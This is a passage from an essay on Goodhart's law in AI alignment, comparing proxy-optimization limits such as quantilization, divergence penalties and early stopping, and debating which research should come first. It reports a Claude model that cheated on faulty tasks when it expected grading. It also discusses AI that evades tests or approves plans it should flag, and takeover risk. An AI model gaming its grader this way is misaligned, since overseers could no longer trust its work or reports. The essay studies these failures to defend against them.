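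Shah admitted that things could turn out this way, and had only an intuition that they wouldn't. Wentworth still thought repeated improvement was worth trying, but wouldn't rely heavily on it without a reliable way to check that it was working. In the follow-up discussion, he put the chance that AI would be aligned by default at 20% or more.

Wentworth's objection is strongest when the only way to find an error is to wait for it to appear. But testers can search for errors deliberately, and a strong search finds rare ones much faster than random checks. This supplies some of the missing data, provided the tests do no lasting harm and people can recognize a bad result. An AI could help them search, but if it shares the error, it may approve plans it should report.

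### What would favor each side

Both Shah and Wentworth would expect common errors to fall, so a fall doesn't show which of them is right. The drop in cheating between the two Claude models could be the start of the process Shah describes or the easy part of the one Wentworth describes.

A better test would track serious errors over several generations of AI. For each generation, testers would search for highly rated plans as hard as the AI can and record how often the best-rated plan was bad. If that rate kept falling even as the search grew stronger, it would be good evidence for Shah's view that repeated improvement works. If common errors disappeared but the search kept finding serious ones, Wentworth's view would look more likely.

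Researchers could also hide some kinds of error from designers and their AI assistants, who would repair the rest. If the repairs also removed the hidden errors, the improvement would have extended to cases the designers had no data on. If each repair removed only the error it targeted, Wentworth's point about ground truth would hold.

The natural abstraction hypothesis needs to be tested on extreme cases. Researchers could take a concept from inside a model, search for the cases that score highest on it, and ask people whether those cases fit. The hypothesis predicts that people will still agree as the search gets stronger, and that they will agree more with better models. If "apple" passed but "a good life" failed, that would support Yudkowsky's view. If both passed but the model still acted against the concept during a task, his separate doubt about aiming would be the more serious problem.

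## What limiting optimization achieves and what it costs

If better models don't shrink the mismatch fast enough, developers can lower the risk by limiting how hard a system optimizes. Whether they should prioritize such limits depends on how much protection the limits give and how much useful work they prevent. Under Goldilocks' Law, some amount of optimization pressure helps even with a very poor proxy, but developers need a way to find that amount.

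### Choosing at random from the better options

MIRI's *New paper* (2015) describes quantilization, a proposal by Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the institute. A quantilizer works in four steps:

1. Start with a distribution of ordinary actions, for example weighted by how likely a person is to take them.
2. Rank the actions by their proxy score.
3. Keep only the top fraction q of the distribution.
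4. Pick an action at random from that fraction, in the original proportions.

With q = 1 the system simply imitates ordinary behavior, and as q approaches 0 it becomes a maximizer.

The guarantee comes from the last two steps. An action with ordinary probability p either drops out or ends up with a probability of at most p/q. If the harm that the proxy overlooks is never negative, then:

expected harm = sum of (new probability × harm) ≤ sum of (p/q × harm) = ordinary expected harm ÷ q

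Suppose the people who plan maintenance for a power company cause a billion-dollar blackout once in a million decisions, an expected harm of $1,000 per decision. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 would cause a blackout in at most 1 in 10,000 decisions, so its expected harm is at most $100,000 per decision, even if the proxy rates the blackout plans above all others. A maximizer with that same proxy would cause a blackout every time.

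Taylor also proved that no other strategy does better under these assumptions. If designers know only the average harm of ordinary behavior, a single action could account for all of that harm, so a strategy that makes one action 1,000 times as likely as usual might multiply the harm by 1,000. To guarantee that harm increases no more than 100-fold, a strategy can't make any action more than 100 times as likely as usual. Quantilization achieves the highest proxy score within that limit.

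The same bound applies to best-of-n, with n in place of 1/q, because each of the n draws has only the ordinary chance of producing a given action. In the earlier model of rare bad plans, the risk was roughly the share of bad plans times n. Quantilization keeps that multiplier low without changing the relationship.

This bound also applies to indirect dangers, such as building a maximizer. A system that only has to score well enough might build one to reach that score. A quantilizer does so at most 1/q times as often as people would, so the risk stays small if people almost never do it.

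### Where the guarantee ends

The derivation fails if some actions are much better than their proxy scores. Suppose 1% of ordinary actions have a hidden benefit of 100 and another 1% have a hidden harm of 100. These cancel out, so ordinary behavior has no hidden harm on average. But if the harmful actions fill the top 1% by proxy score, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 causes a hidden harm of 100 every time. Carey (2019) proved in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* that when hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited, only imitation keeps a guarantee. The essay *when to use quantilization* presents this as the right model for fully general, autonomous tasks, because actions in such tasks can have complex effects far into the future.

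Quantilization also gives weaker protection over repeated decisions. If a system quantilizes ten decisions in a row with q = 0.1, each choice can be ten times as likely as usual, so a particular sequence of choices can be 10 billion times as likely. Designers could rank whole plans instead of single steps, but the system would then have far less room to improve on ordinary behavior.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, using human demonstrations as ordinary behavior. In one task, a one-legged robot was supposed to hop forward, but the proxy rewarded leaning forward. An agent that maximized the proxy leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers did better than full optimization in all three tasks, but they clearly beat plain imitation only in the hopping task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse in the other two. The theoretical guarantee applied only to one of those two, a pinball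 game. The guarantee assumes exact sampling from the top fraction, while Carey's quantilizers were neural networks that learned to approximate this sampling from a limited set of demonstrations.

### Staying close to the starting model

Developers who train language models on human feedback commonly use a softer limit, a penalty on KL divergence from the starting model. Because KL divergence is an average, a policy can depart very far from the starting model in very rare cases with almost no penalty.

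Kwa and colleagues proved a theorem about this weakness. If the proxy's error is heavy-tailed and true value is light-tailed, some policies achieve arbitrarily high proxy reward with arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting model, yet do no better than that model on the true goal. Such a policy almost always behaves normally but occasionally produces an answer with an enormous proxy error.

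For example, take the same heavy-tailed error as before, which exceeds any number x above 1 with probability 1/x³. A new policy raises the chance of an error above some level t to 10/t and otherwise leaves behavior alone. In each row of this table, the average proxy score rises by about 15:

| Errors the policy favors | Chance at the start | Chance under the new policy | KL divergence (nats) | Rényi divergence of order 2 (nats) |
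|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 100 | 1 in a million | 10% | 1.06 | 9.2 |
| Above 10,000 | 1 in a trillion | 0.1% | 0.02 | 13.8 |
| Above 1 million | 1 in 10¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 | 18.4 |

The larger the error, the less often the policy has to produce answers that exploit it, and the smaller the KL divergence. In the last row, 99,999 answers in 100,000 are of the same kind as before, so the average quality hardly changes.

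The theorem shows that such policies exist, not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence will both grow, in which case true value may grow too. Designers can also rule out this failure by capping the reward.

The table's last column shows a stricter measure. Rényi divergence of order 2 depends on the squares of the probability ratios, so a huge departure counts heavily even if it is rare. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) proved that limiting Rényi divergence also limits the growth of proxy reward for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards. Limiting proxy reward doesn't by itself make true value rise. The team then trained a small language model on proxy scores made heavy-tailed by raising their size to the sixth, eighth or tenth power. Scores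 from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed with a KL penalty, but typically rose and leveled off with Rényi penalties.

### Proxies that correlate with the goal

A penalty on changes to individual actions can be small even when those changes lead to very different situations. A driver who turns the wheel slightly differently for one second may end up in a ditch. Cassidy Laidlaw, Shivam Singhal and Anca Dragan showed that a KL penalty on actions can be ineffective for this reason. They proposed instead limiting changes in how often each situation occurs.

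They study proxies that correlate with the true goal under the starting policy but may stop doing so under optimization. Their guarantee uses chi-squared divergence, written χ², which measures the same departures as Rényi divergence of order 2 on a different scale:

gain in true value ≥ [gain in proxy − √((1 − r²) × χ²)] ÷ r

Here r is the correlation between proxy and true value under the starting policy, and both gains are in standard deviations. The formula comes from splitting the proxy into a part proportional to true value and a remainder uncorrelated with it. The remainder can raise the proxy by at most the square root in the formula, so any further gain must come from true value.

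Suppose r is 0.8. If a new policy gains 0.9 on the proxy with a χ² of 1, true value must rise by at least (0.9 − 0.6) ÷ 0.8, or about 0.38. If further training raises the proxy gain to 1.5 and χ² to 9, the lower limit becomes (1.5 − 1.8) ÷ 0.8, or about −0.38, so true value could fall.

Designers can estimate r by watching the starting policy, which makes this bound more practical than one that depends on the unseen tail. Rare disasters can still distort the estimate. A one-in-a-million outcome worth −1,000,000 adds about a million to the variance of true value. If ordinary outcomes vary by only a few points, the real correlation could be close to zero, while testers who never saw the disaster might measure 0.8.

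### What measurements of reward models show

The theorem about KL penalties matters less if real reward models have light-tailed errors. Kwa and colleagues found that most of the models they measured looked light-tailed. They also searched directly for strings of text with unusually high scores. A policy that used the best string 1% of the time would have had a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gained less than 0.03 points of reward. The strings were too improbable, and their scores too modest, for the extra reward to outweigh the KL penalty.

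Newer measurements mostly agree. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) examined a more recent reward model's scores for attempts at competition mathematics problems. In nine additional cases chosen to check an earlier finding, the top 20% of scores followed a normal curve closely, although the rest did not. Zhang and colleagues also report that widely used open reward models often look light-tailed on familiar kinds of prompts. But extreme values are scarce, so the shape of a tail is hard to establish. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (2026) points out that Kwa and colleagues did not fit a standard statistical model of extreme values or check whether such a fit would be stable.

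Light tails don't make a proxy safe, either. Suppose right answers score 1 point higher than wrong ones on average, and both sets of scores follow normal distributions. The standard deviation is 1 for right answers and 1.25 for wrong ones. With a few samples, the higher average usually lets a right answer win. With many samples, the highest score depends mainly on the spread, so wrong answers eventually take over. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, estimate roughly where this happens:

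n = exp[(difference in averages)² ÷ (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)]

This gives about 3,000 samples in the example, but only 7 if the standard deviation for wrong answers is 1.5. A test for heavy tails would find nothing wrong in either case.

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the highest-scoring answers were right. It covered 65 combinations of 13 reward models and five kinds of tasks, with 32 answers to each question. In 59 combinations, the top eighth of answers by score were right at least as often as the average answer. The six exceptions were all in code generation. One reward model was most accurate when choosing between two answers and 5.9 percentage points less accurate when choosing from 32. For three others, any selection reduced accuracy, and choosing from 32 answers lowered it by 7.6 to 17.1 points compared with taking one at random.

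The spread of the highest scores poorly predicted which combinations would benefit from a lower cap on n. Checking whether the highest-scoring answers were correct worked much better, as did the ordinary test of how often the reward model ranked a right answer above a wrong one. This suggests that scores alone are not enough to certify a reward model. Even the better checks cover only the amount of search that testers tried. Gui and colleagues proved that no set of 32 answers can show that choosing from 1,000 is safe, because the error may appear only in larger sets.

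### Stopping before the peak

Developers can also stop training before performance on the true goal starts to fall. In *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) explain geometrically why it falls. They represent each policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, counting later steps less. The possible policies form a many-dimensional shape with flat walls, and each reward function is a direction within it, along which the reward rises.

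In a simple example, the proxy is how many kilometers north a walker has gone, and true value is that distance plus twice the distance east. In an open field, each kilometer north raises both by 1. Then the walker reaches a fence that runs northwest. To go another kilometer north, they must also go a kilometer west, so the proxy rises by 1 and true value falls by 1. If the fence ran northeast instead, following it would raise both.

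Optimization keeps running into walls, and each one can turn it further from the proxy's own direction. The proxy therefore rises more slowly per unit of movement, and there is more room for the true goal to fall. This slowdown provides a warning that doesn't require measuring the true goal. If designers know that the angle between the two goals is at most θ, they should stop when:

proxy gain per unit of movement < sin θ × proxy gain per unit in the open

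In the field, the angle between the goals is 63°, so the threshold is its sine, 0.89. The walker gains only 0.71 km north per kilometer walked along the fence, so under the rule the walker should stop there. If designers knew that the angle was at most 30°, the threshold would be 0.5 and the walker could safely continue.

Karwowski and colleagues ran experiments in small simulated worlds and found that true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of them. Their stopping rule prevented the fall every time, but it lost between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the type and size of the world. The loss is this large because the rule stops optimization as soon as continuing would lower the reward under any possible true goal within the angle, even if it would raise the reward under most of the others.

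The guarantee also depends on the angle θ. If θ is larger than designers assume, stopping early may prevent none of the harm. The angle depends partly on situations nobody has tested, so an unknown disaster can make it much larger than any estimate. In large environments, calculating how often a policy reaches each situation also takes a lot of computation and gives imprecise results.

Neth considers a less demanding approach called "chill optimization". People optimize the best proxy they can find and watch only whether things are getting better or worse. When things get worse, they stop, look for a better proxy and start again. Neth prefers this to a method that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proposed, which keeps changing the proxy to include the features where a shift in resources would matter most and least. That method requires people to measure every feature and its effect on true value,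 and if they could do that, they would hardly need a proxy.

Chill optimization needs a reliable and timely sign of decline. Neth notes that harm may appear late or have another cause, such as a natural disaster. In the earlier example of a recommendation system, true value fell fastest at the very end, so even a short delay would have caused a large loss. In the model of rare bad plans, there is no decline to notice because everything goes well until the system picks a disastrous one. People must also be able to stop the system, which brings back the problem with Shah's undo button.

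### Turner's challenge: agents that don't search for flaws

All of these methods assume a system that searches for whatever its evaluator rates highest. The alignment researcher Alex Turner argued in 2022 that a well-built agent doesn't have to do this, and that its values therefore don't have to be robust to an extreme search.

Turner compares two children whose mother wants them to work hard. One cares about working hard, and the other cares about finding plans that an imagined version of the mother would rate as hard work. The second child has a reason to look for plans that fool the imagined mother, but the first doesn't, because a plan that only looks like hard work wouldn't involve working hard. The first child's idea of hard work may be vague, or wrong in strange cases, but the child isn't looking for those cases.

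Turner concludes that designers create much of their own problem by building a system to maximize an evaluator's ratings and then trying to make the evaluator impossible to fool. Human values probably don't meet that standard either. Some combination of drugs and flattery might persuade a loving parent to abandon their family, but a parent who foresees this avoids the drugs and flattery. An agent can likewise use its present values to avoid situations that would mislead it.

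This seriously challenges the claim that stronger search must find and choose the proxy's errors, but an agent can select errors without looking for them. The first child still compares plans and chooses the one that seems best. If a few terrible plans look excellent to this child, the child will almost certainly find one by comparing enough plans, as in the model of rare bad plans, and will choose it without intending to cheat. Foresight helps only with errors the child can recognize or at least suspect.

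Turner could answer that a wise agent would know its judgment is unreliable and would consider fewer plans or avoid very strange ones. That is a reasonable hope, but such an agent would be limiting its own optimization, much as a quantilizer does. Designers would still need to know how much it can search before its judgment fails.

Training can itself be a powerful search, even if the resulting agent never searches for flaws, because developers keep whatever behavior earns high scores. It may also produce an agent like the second child, which aims for high evaluations. The version of Claude that Anthropic trained on faulty tasks readily cheated when it expected a grade. Turner's argument describes an agent worth building, whose values would have to withstand less optimization pressure, but developers still need a training method that reliably produces it.

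### What the limits cost

A quantilizer limits the probability of unusual actions, whether they are brilliant or terrible. If a person has a one-in-a-trillion chance of writing down the solution to a hard chemistry problem, a quantilizer with q = 0.01 has at most a one-in-10-billion chance. As *Quantilizers and Generative Models* points out, a system that behaves like a random good person is very unlikely to take over the world, but it is also very unlikely to solve problems in quantum chemistry. Lowering q raises the maximum probability of both outcomes.

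Some limits on optimization don't reduce performance. When Gui and colleagues used part of their data to choose a maximum n and tested it on the rest, accuracy in the six bad combinations rose by 9.2 percentage points compared with always choosing from 32 answers. They could leave n at 32 wherever they found no problem, because they had answers they could check. Performance suffers most when designers can't tell where the proxy fails and have to apply a cautious limit everywhere, as Karwowski and colleagues did.

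Competition makes that drawback harder to accept. The simplest quantilizer draws about 1/q samples and keeps the best, so 100 samples give 6.6 bits of optimization and a million give only 20. According to *Quantilizers and Generative Models*, developers could probably get more ability for their money from larger models and longer training. A company that relied on quantilization might therefore lose customers to one that didn't, as Wentworth feared would happen with slow, reversible action.

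One commenter on the essay suggested training a second model on the selected outputs, so that developers would need to do the sampling only once. This could greatly reduce the compute that quantilization needs, but it would weaken the guarantee if developers repeated the process with each new model as the baseline. Six rounds with q = 0.1 could multiply the original behavior's expected harm by a million.

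Designers also have to specify what counts as ordinary. They could train a model on human writing and use it to predict how a good, capable person would do the task. But the model might imitate someone who only believes they are good, or an AI that pretends to be a good person. A human baseline is also less informative for tasks that no human has done.

Checking the baseline takes a lot of data, as random testing did in the model of rare bad plans. With q = 0.01, testers willing to accept a 1% risk per decision would need to see about 30,000 ordinary plans without a bad one. For a risk of one in a million, they would need about 300 million. They would also have to recognize a disastrous plan before anyone carried it out.

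## Whether the combined view settles which research comes first

Someone who accepts the combined view may still have to choose between funding research to improve an AI's concepts and research to limit its search. The dispute between Wentworth and Shah mixes three questions that bear on this choice: which factor causes the harm, which is harder to fix, and where additional effort would do the most good. The combined view helps mainly with the first.

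### Which factor causes the harm

Where harm requires both mismatch and pressure, it makes no sense to ask which is the central cause in general, just as it makes no sense to ask whether fuel or oxygen is the central cause of fires. In the model of rare bad plans, a system that examines a million plans has a 63% risk of disaster if one plan in a million is disastrous. If designers remove every disastrous plan, the risk falls to zero. If they instead make the system take the first plan it examines, the risk falls to one in a million. Removing either factor eliminates practically all of the risk, so the shares attributed to the two factors add up to almost 200%.

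People single out one cause when they take the other for granted. Investigators blame a house fire on a gas leak rather than on oxygen because every house contains oxygen. If the fire were in a tank that workers normally keep full of nitrogen, they would blame whoever let the air in. Similarly, someone who expects every powerful AI to search hard will blame a failure on bad concepts, and someone who expects concepts always to be slightly wrong will blame it on the search.

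Wentworth's dangerous tools are an exception. They optimize nothing, so developers can't make them safer by weakening a search. Developers can only translate requests better, use the tools less often or find ways to undo the tools' mistakes.

A system can also fail without a wrong target or a strong search, simply by behaving erratically. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measured how much of AI models' error is of this kind. They gave each model the same task many times, usually at least 30, and split its error into two parts:

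error = bias² + variance

Bias is error that the attempts share, such as always choosing the same wrong answer, while variance comes from differences between attempts. For example, if bias² is 4 and variance is 6, averaging six independent attempts cuts the variance to 1 but leaves the bias unchanged, so the total error falls from 10 to 5.

When models reasoned or acted for longer, variance accounted for a larger share of their error on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. Even on the same science question or programming task, longer attempts were much less consistent than shorter ones but did about equally well. Hägele and colleagues therefore expect failures on hard tasks to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

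The models they tested, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, are well behind today's. They also used tasks with clear right answers and, in their view, no serious flaws in the training objective. The results therefore provide little evidence about how consistently a model would pursue a bad target that its training had rewarded.

### Which factor is harder to fix

According to Wentworth, AI is dangerous because of extreme capability, and alignment is difficult because of translation. Even if translation is the harder problem, that doesn't settle whether researchers should work on it first. Difficulty can be a reason to start early, because the work takes longer, or to work on something else, where the same effort would achieve more.

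Suppose better concepts would take ten years of research and workable limits would take two. If AI becomes dangerous in 12 years, researchers should start on concepts now and can leave limits until later. If it becomes dangerous in five years, the concepts will come too late unless limits give researchers more time. So if Christiano's warning of a high risk of takeover within three years is correct, it is a strong reason to work on limits now.

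Nobody knows how difficult alignment is, either. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* ranks possible worlds by what it would take to align an AI powerful enough to transform society. At level 1, the AI does roughly what people mean without special training. At level 2, careful training on human feedback is enough. By level 6, people need tools for reading a model's internal workings and help from AI with supervision. At level 8, dangerous behavior appears too suddenly for experiments to help, so researchers need a theory of it in advance. At level 10, alignment is impossible.

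Which research is most urgent depends on the level of alignment difficulty. The search for True Names would be unnecessary at level 2, essential at level 8, and useless at level 10, where only a halt to development would help. *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty* also explains why some alignment researchers think others are doing harm. A method too weak for the actual level can still make an AI more useful and make it look safe, which speeds up development and hides the problem.

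### Where the next unit of effort does most good

In the model of rare bad plans, a tenfold cut in the share of disastrous plans lowers the risk as much as a tenfold cut in the number of plans examined. The last column of this table assumes that the quality of harmless plans follows a normal distribution, and gives the expected quality of the best one in standard deviations above the average:

| Share of plans that are disastrous | Plans examined | Chance of disaster | Best harmless plan |
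|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 million | 1 million | 63% | 4.9 |
| 1 in 1 million | 100,000 | 9.5% | 4.4 |
| 1 in 10 million | 1 million | 9.5% | 4.9 |
| 1 in 1 million | 10,000 | 1% | 3.9 |
| 1 in 10 million | 100,000 | 1% | 4.4 |
| 1 in 100 million | 1 million | 1% | 4.9 |

The harm requires both the error and the search, but one of them can still deserve priority because reducing it has smaller drawbacks. Reducing the search takes little research but makes the best plan worse. Reducing the error avoids that loss in performance, but it may take years of research, and the research may fail.

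The first tenfold cut in search, from a million plans to 100,000, is worthwhile even if a disaster does no damage beyond wasting the plan. It lowers the value of a successful plan from 4.9 to 4.4 standard deviations of plan quality but raises the chance of success from 37% to 90%, so the average value rises from 1.8 to 4.0. A second cut, to 10,000 plans, is worthwhile only if a disaster does more than about 2 standard deviations of damage. That threshold is about 64 for a third cut and about 800 for a fourth.

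Each further cut sacrifices more quality and prevents less harm than the one before. In this example, restraint should come first, and improving concepts becomes more useful than further restraint once developers have made the cuts that sacrifice little quality. If the disaster is human extinction, though, even the fourth cut may be worth the loss in quality.

When disaster is almost certain, searching slightly less or slightly improving the system's concepts barely lowers the risk. If one plan in 10,000 is disastrous and the system examines a million, a tenfold cut in either the share of disastrous plans or the number examined leaves the risk above 99.99%. Only very large cuts help, and developers can make one in the search immediately by switching the system off, but they can't improve its concepts that quickly.

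The value of more effort also depends on what other people are already doing. Chris Olah, a researcher at Anthropic who suggested the idea behind *Ten Levels of AI Alignment Difficulty*, recommends pursuing any method beyond the "present margin of safety research", meaning one that would reduce the risk in some scenarios and that nobody would otherwise work on. This divides up the work sensibly, but it ignores scenarios in which a method does harm by hiding problems.

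### The case for concepts first

The best argument for starting with concepts assumes that optimization pressure will keep growing. As it grows, the risk of disaster approaches 100% if the share of disastrous plans stays above some fixed level greater than zero. Developers could cap the search, but all of them would have to respect the cap forever, while researchers would have to find an exact target only once.

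This argument, though, supports exact targets much more strongly than targets that are merely better. If each generation of AI searches ten times as widely as the last, cutting the target's error tenfold delays the problem by one generation, and so does cutting the search tenfold.

In the comments under *Why Agent Foundations?*, Wentworth describes how researchers might recognize an exact formulation. He imagines people in 1665 looking for the right concept of force. They could measure force by how far a spring stretches, but they would have little reason to trust this measure in other situations. Today's concept is trustworthy largely because force equals mass times acceleration in an enormous range of experiments. To find this relationship, people needed good concepts of mass and acceleration too. For the same reason, Wentworth expects research on human values to lead to research on goals,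 world models and abstraction.

An exact formula can still fail if the person applying it makes a false assumption. One commenter pointed out that two signals can each reveal nothing about a secret but reveal it together. Suppose a device's secret key is a single bit, 0 or 1, and its power consumption shows a random bit. Its radio leak is 1 if the two bits differ and 0 if they match. Each signal has zero mutual information with the key, but an eavesdropper who measures both can work out the key. The engineers should have required zero mutual information between the key and all the signals taken together. Wentworth and another commenter thought precise formulations were useful partly because they make such assumptions explicit. A proof can rule out many unforeseen problems at once, and if one of its assumptions turns out to be false, engineers know what to fix.

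Hägele and colleagues have a different reason for making targets a priority. They divide bias into two parts: the model may not fully pursue its training objective, and the objective may not be what people intended. They worry that as models improve, variance and the first kind of bias will shrink towards zero, leaving the wrong objective as the main source of error.

They also trained networks of different sizes to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks reduced bias much faster than variance, which suggests that they learned what to aim for sooner than how to get there consistently. But the researchers had specified the target correctly, and a network that is better at learning its objective will also be better at learning a wrong one. The result therefore doesn't show that specifying the right target is the easier problem.

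Research on concepts should not come first if nobody can find a nearly exact target. One reader of *Why Agent Foundations?* doubted that human values provide one. A person's preferences can contradict each other or concern things that may not exist, such as ghosts. An AI that acted on people's present preferences would inherit these problems, while an AI that sought their approval in hindsight could get it by brainwashing them.

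Wentworth suspects that values look messy mainly because nobody has found the right concepts yet. As an undergraduate he thought biology was inherently messy, and he later decided he had been completely wrong. His experience is encouraging, but biologists only have to describe how cells work, while AI designers also have to decide which of a person's conflicting wishes should count.

### The case for restraint first

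If exact targets are out of reach, limits can prevent disaster for a while and give people time to correct mistakes. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* argues for restraint most explicitly. It estimates how much information a safe target needs, assuming that different outcomes have independent values, and concludes from this that people must limit the capabilities of any AI with a fixed target defined by outcomes. The paper also acknowledges that much of the promise of very capable AI comes from such targets, because they let people reward a cure for cancer without knowing how to find one.

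Neth considers it "arguably more tractable" to ensure that people can switch an AI off than to construct the best proxy for every situation. He also defines a measure of how much such a switch could be worth, called ideal proxy loss, which is the best achievable true value minus the true value that results from maximizing the proxy. Finding and using the true target is better than maximizing the proxy only if the value given up to do so is less than this loss.

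In Neth's example of happiness and beauty, the best achievable value is 6.64 and maximizing the proxy leads to 4.25, so optimizing the true target instead would add about 2.4. But an optimizer that starts from (3,3) and uses up the spare budget before making any trade-offs reaches 6.58 before it starts doing harm. If people stopped it there, switching to the true target would add only 0.06. A well-timed stop can therefore be almost as good as having the true target, but people have to notice when true value peaks.

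In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith lists three factors in developing advanced AI safely: progress in safety research, the evaluation of risk, and restraint. This restraint applies to development as a whole, not just to how hard one system searches. It can also protect people from dangerous tools that don't search at all, because developers can wait to build them.

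The time gained through restraint helps only if people use it well, because even a small risk per decision adds up unless the AI's concepts improve or people catch its mistakes. The argument for researching restraint first also fails if competitors ignore the limits or the AI finds a way around them.

### How each kind of research depends on the other

Many limits depend on human concepts. For example, a quantilizer needs a definition of ordinary behavior, and people who plan to stop an AI when things get worse must be able to tell what counts as worse. The limits that interfere least with useful work tend to need the best concepts, because they have to block harmful actions while allowing harmless ones that look similar.

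Cruder limits need much less translation. A cap on computing power, for example, is just a number that inspectors can check without knowing anything about human values. This weakens the claim that neither kind of research can come first. If such caps prevented disaster with acceptable drawbacks, developers could adopt them without waiting for better concepts. The claim would also fail if researchers found an exact target through theory alone, because a system with that target would not need limits on its search.

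Otherwise, research on concepts also depends on restraint. A stronger search can produce kinds of plans that nobody has considered, so a concept that works for one system may fail for its successor. Researchers need to find these failures before anyone carries out the plans.

One way to do this is to search harder in tests than in actual use. Suppose testers have a system draw a million plans and show them only the one the proxy rates highest. They do this three times, and all three winning plans are harmless. In the model, the proxy rates every disastrous plan above the others, so there were none among the three million. The testers can then be 95% confident that at most about one plan in a million is disastrous. If developers limit the system to 10,000 plans in actual use, the risk is at most about 1% per decision. The testers have to read only three plans, but they must be able to tell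 whether a plan is harmless. The method would also miss disastrous plans that the proxy doesn't rate highest.

Tests can become less reliable with repeated use, because developers who keep retrying against the same tests start to select for models that pass them whether or not the models are safe. Anthropic acknowledges this problem in its post on "bumpers", an approach that relies on several separate safety checks because no single attempt to align a model is sure to work. The approach largely does without principled arguments that could establish safety with high confidence.

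Suppose one training attempt in ten produces a safe model. Safe models always pass the test, and flawed ones pass 5% of the time. If developers keep trying until a model passes, 31% of the models they release will be flawed. If a model had to pass six independent tests of this kind, the share would be about one in seven million. But if all six tests rely on the same mistaken idea of good behavior, they will miss the same flaws, and six will be little better than one.
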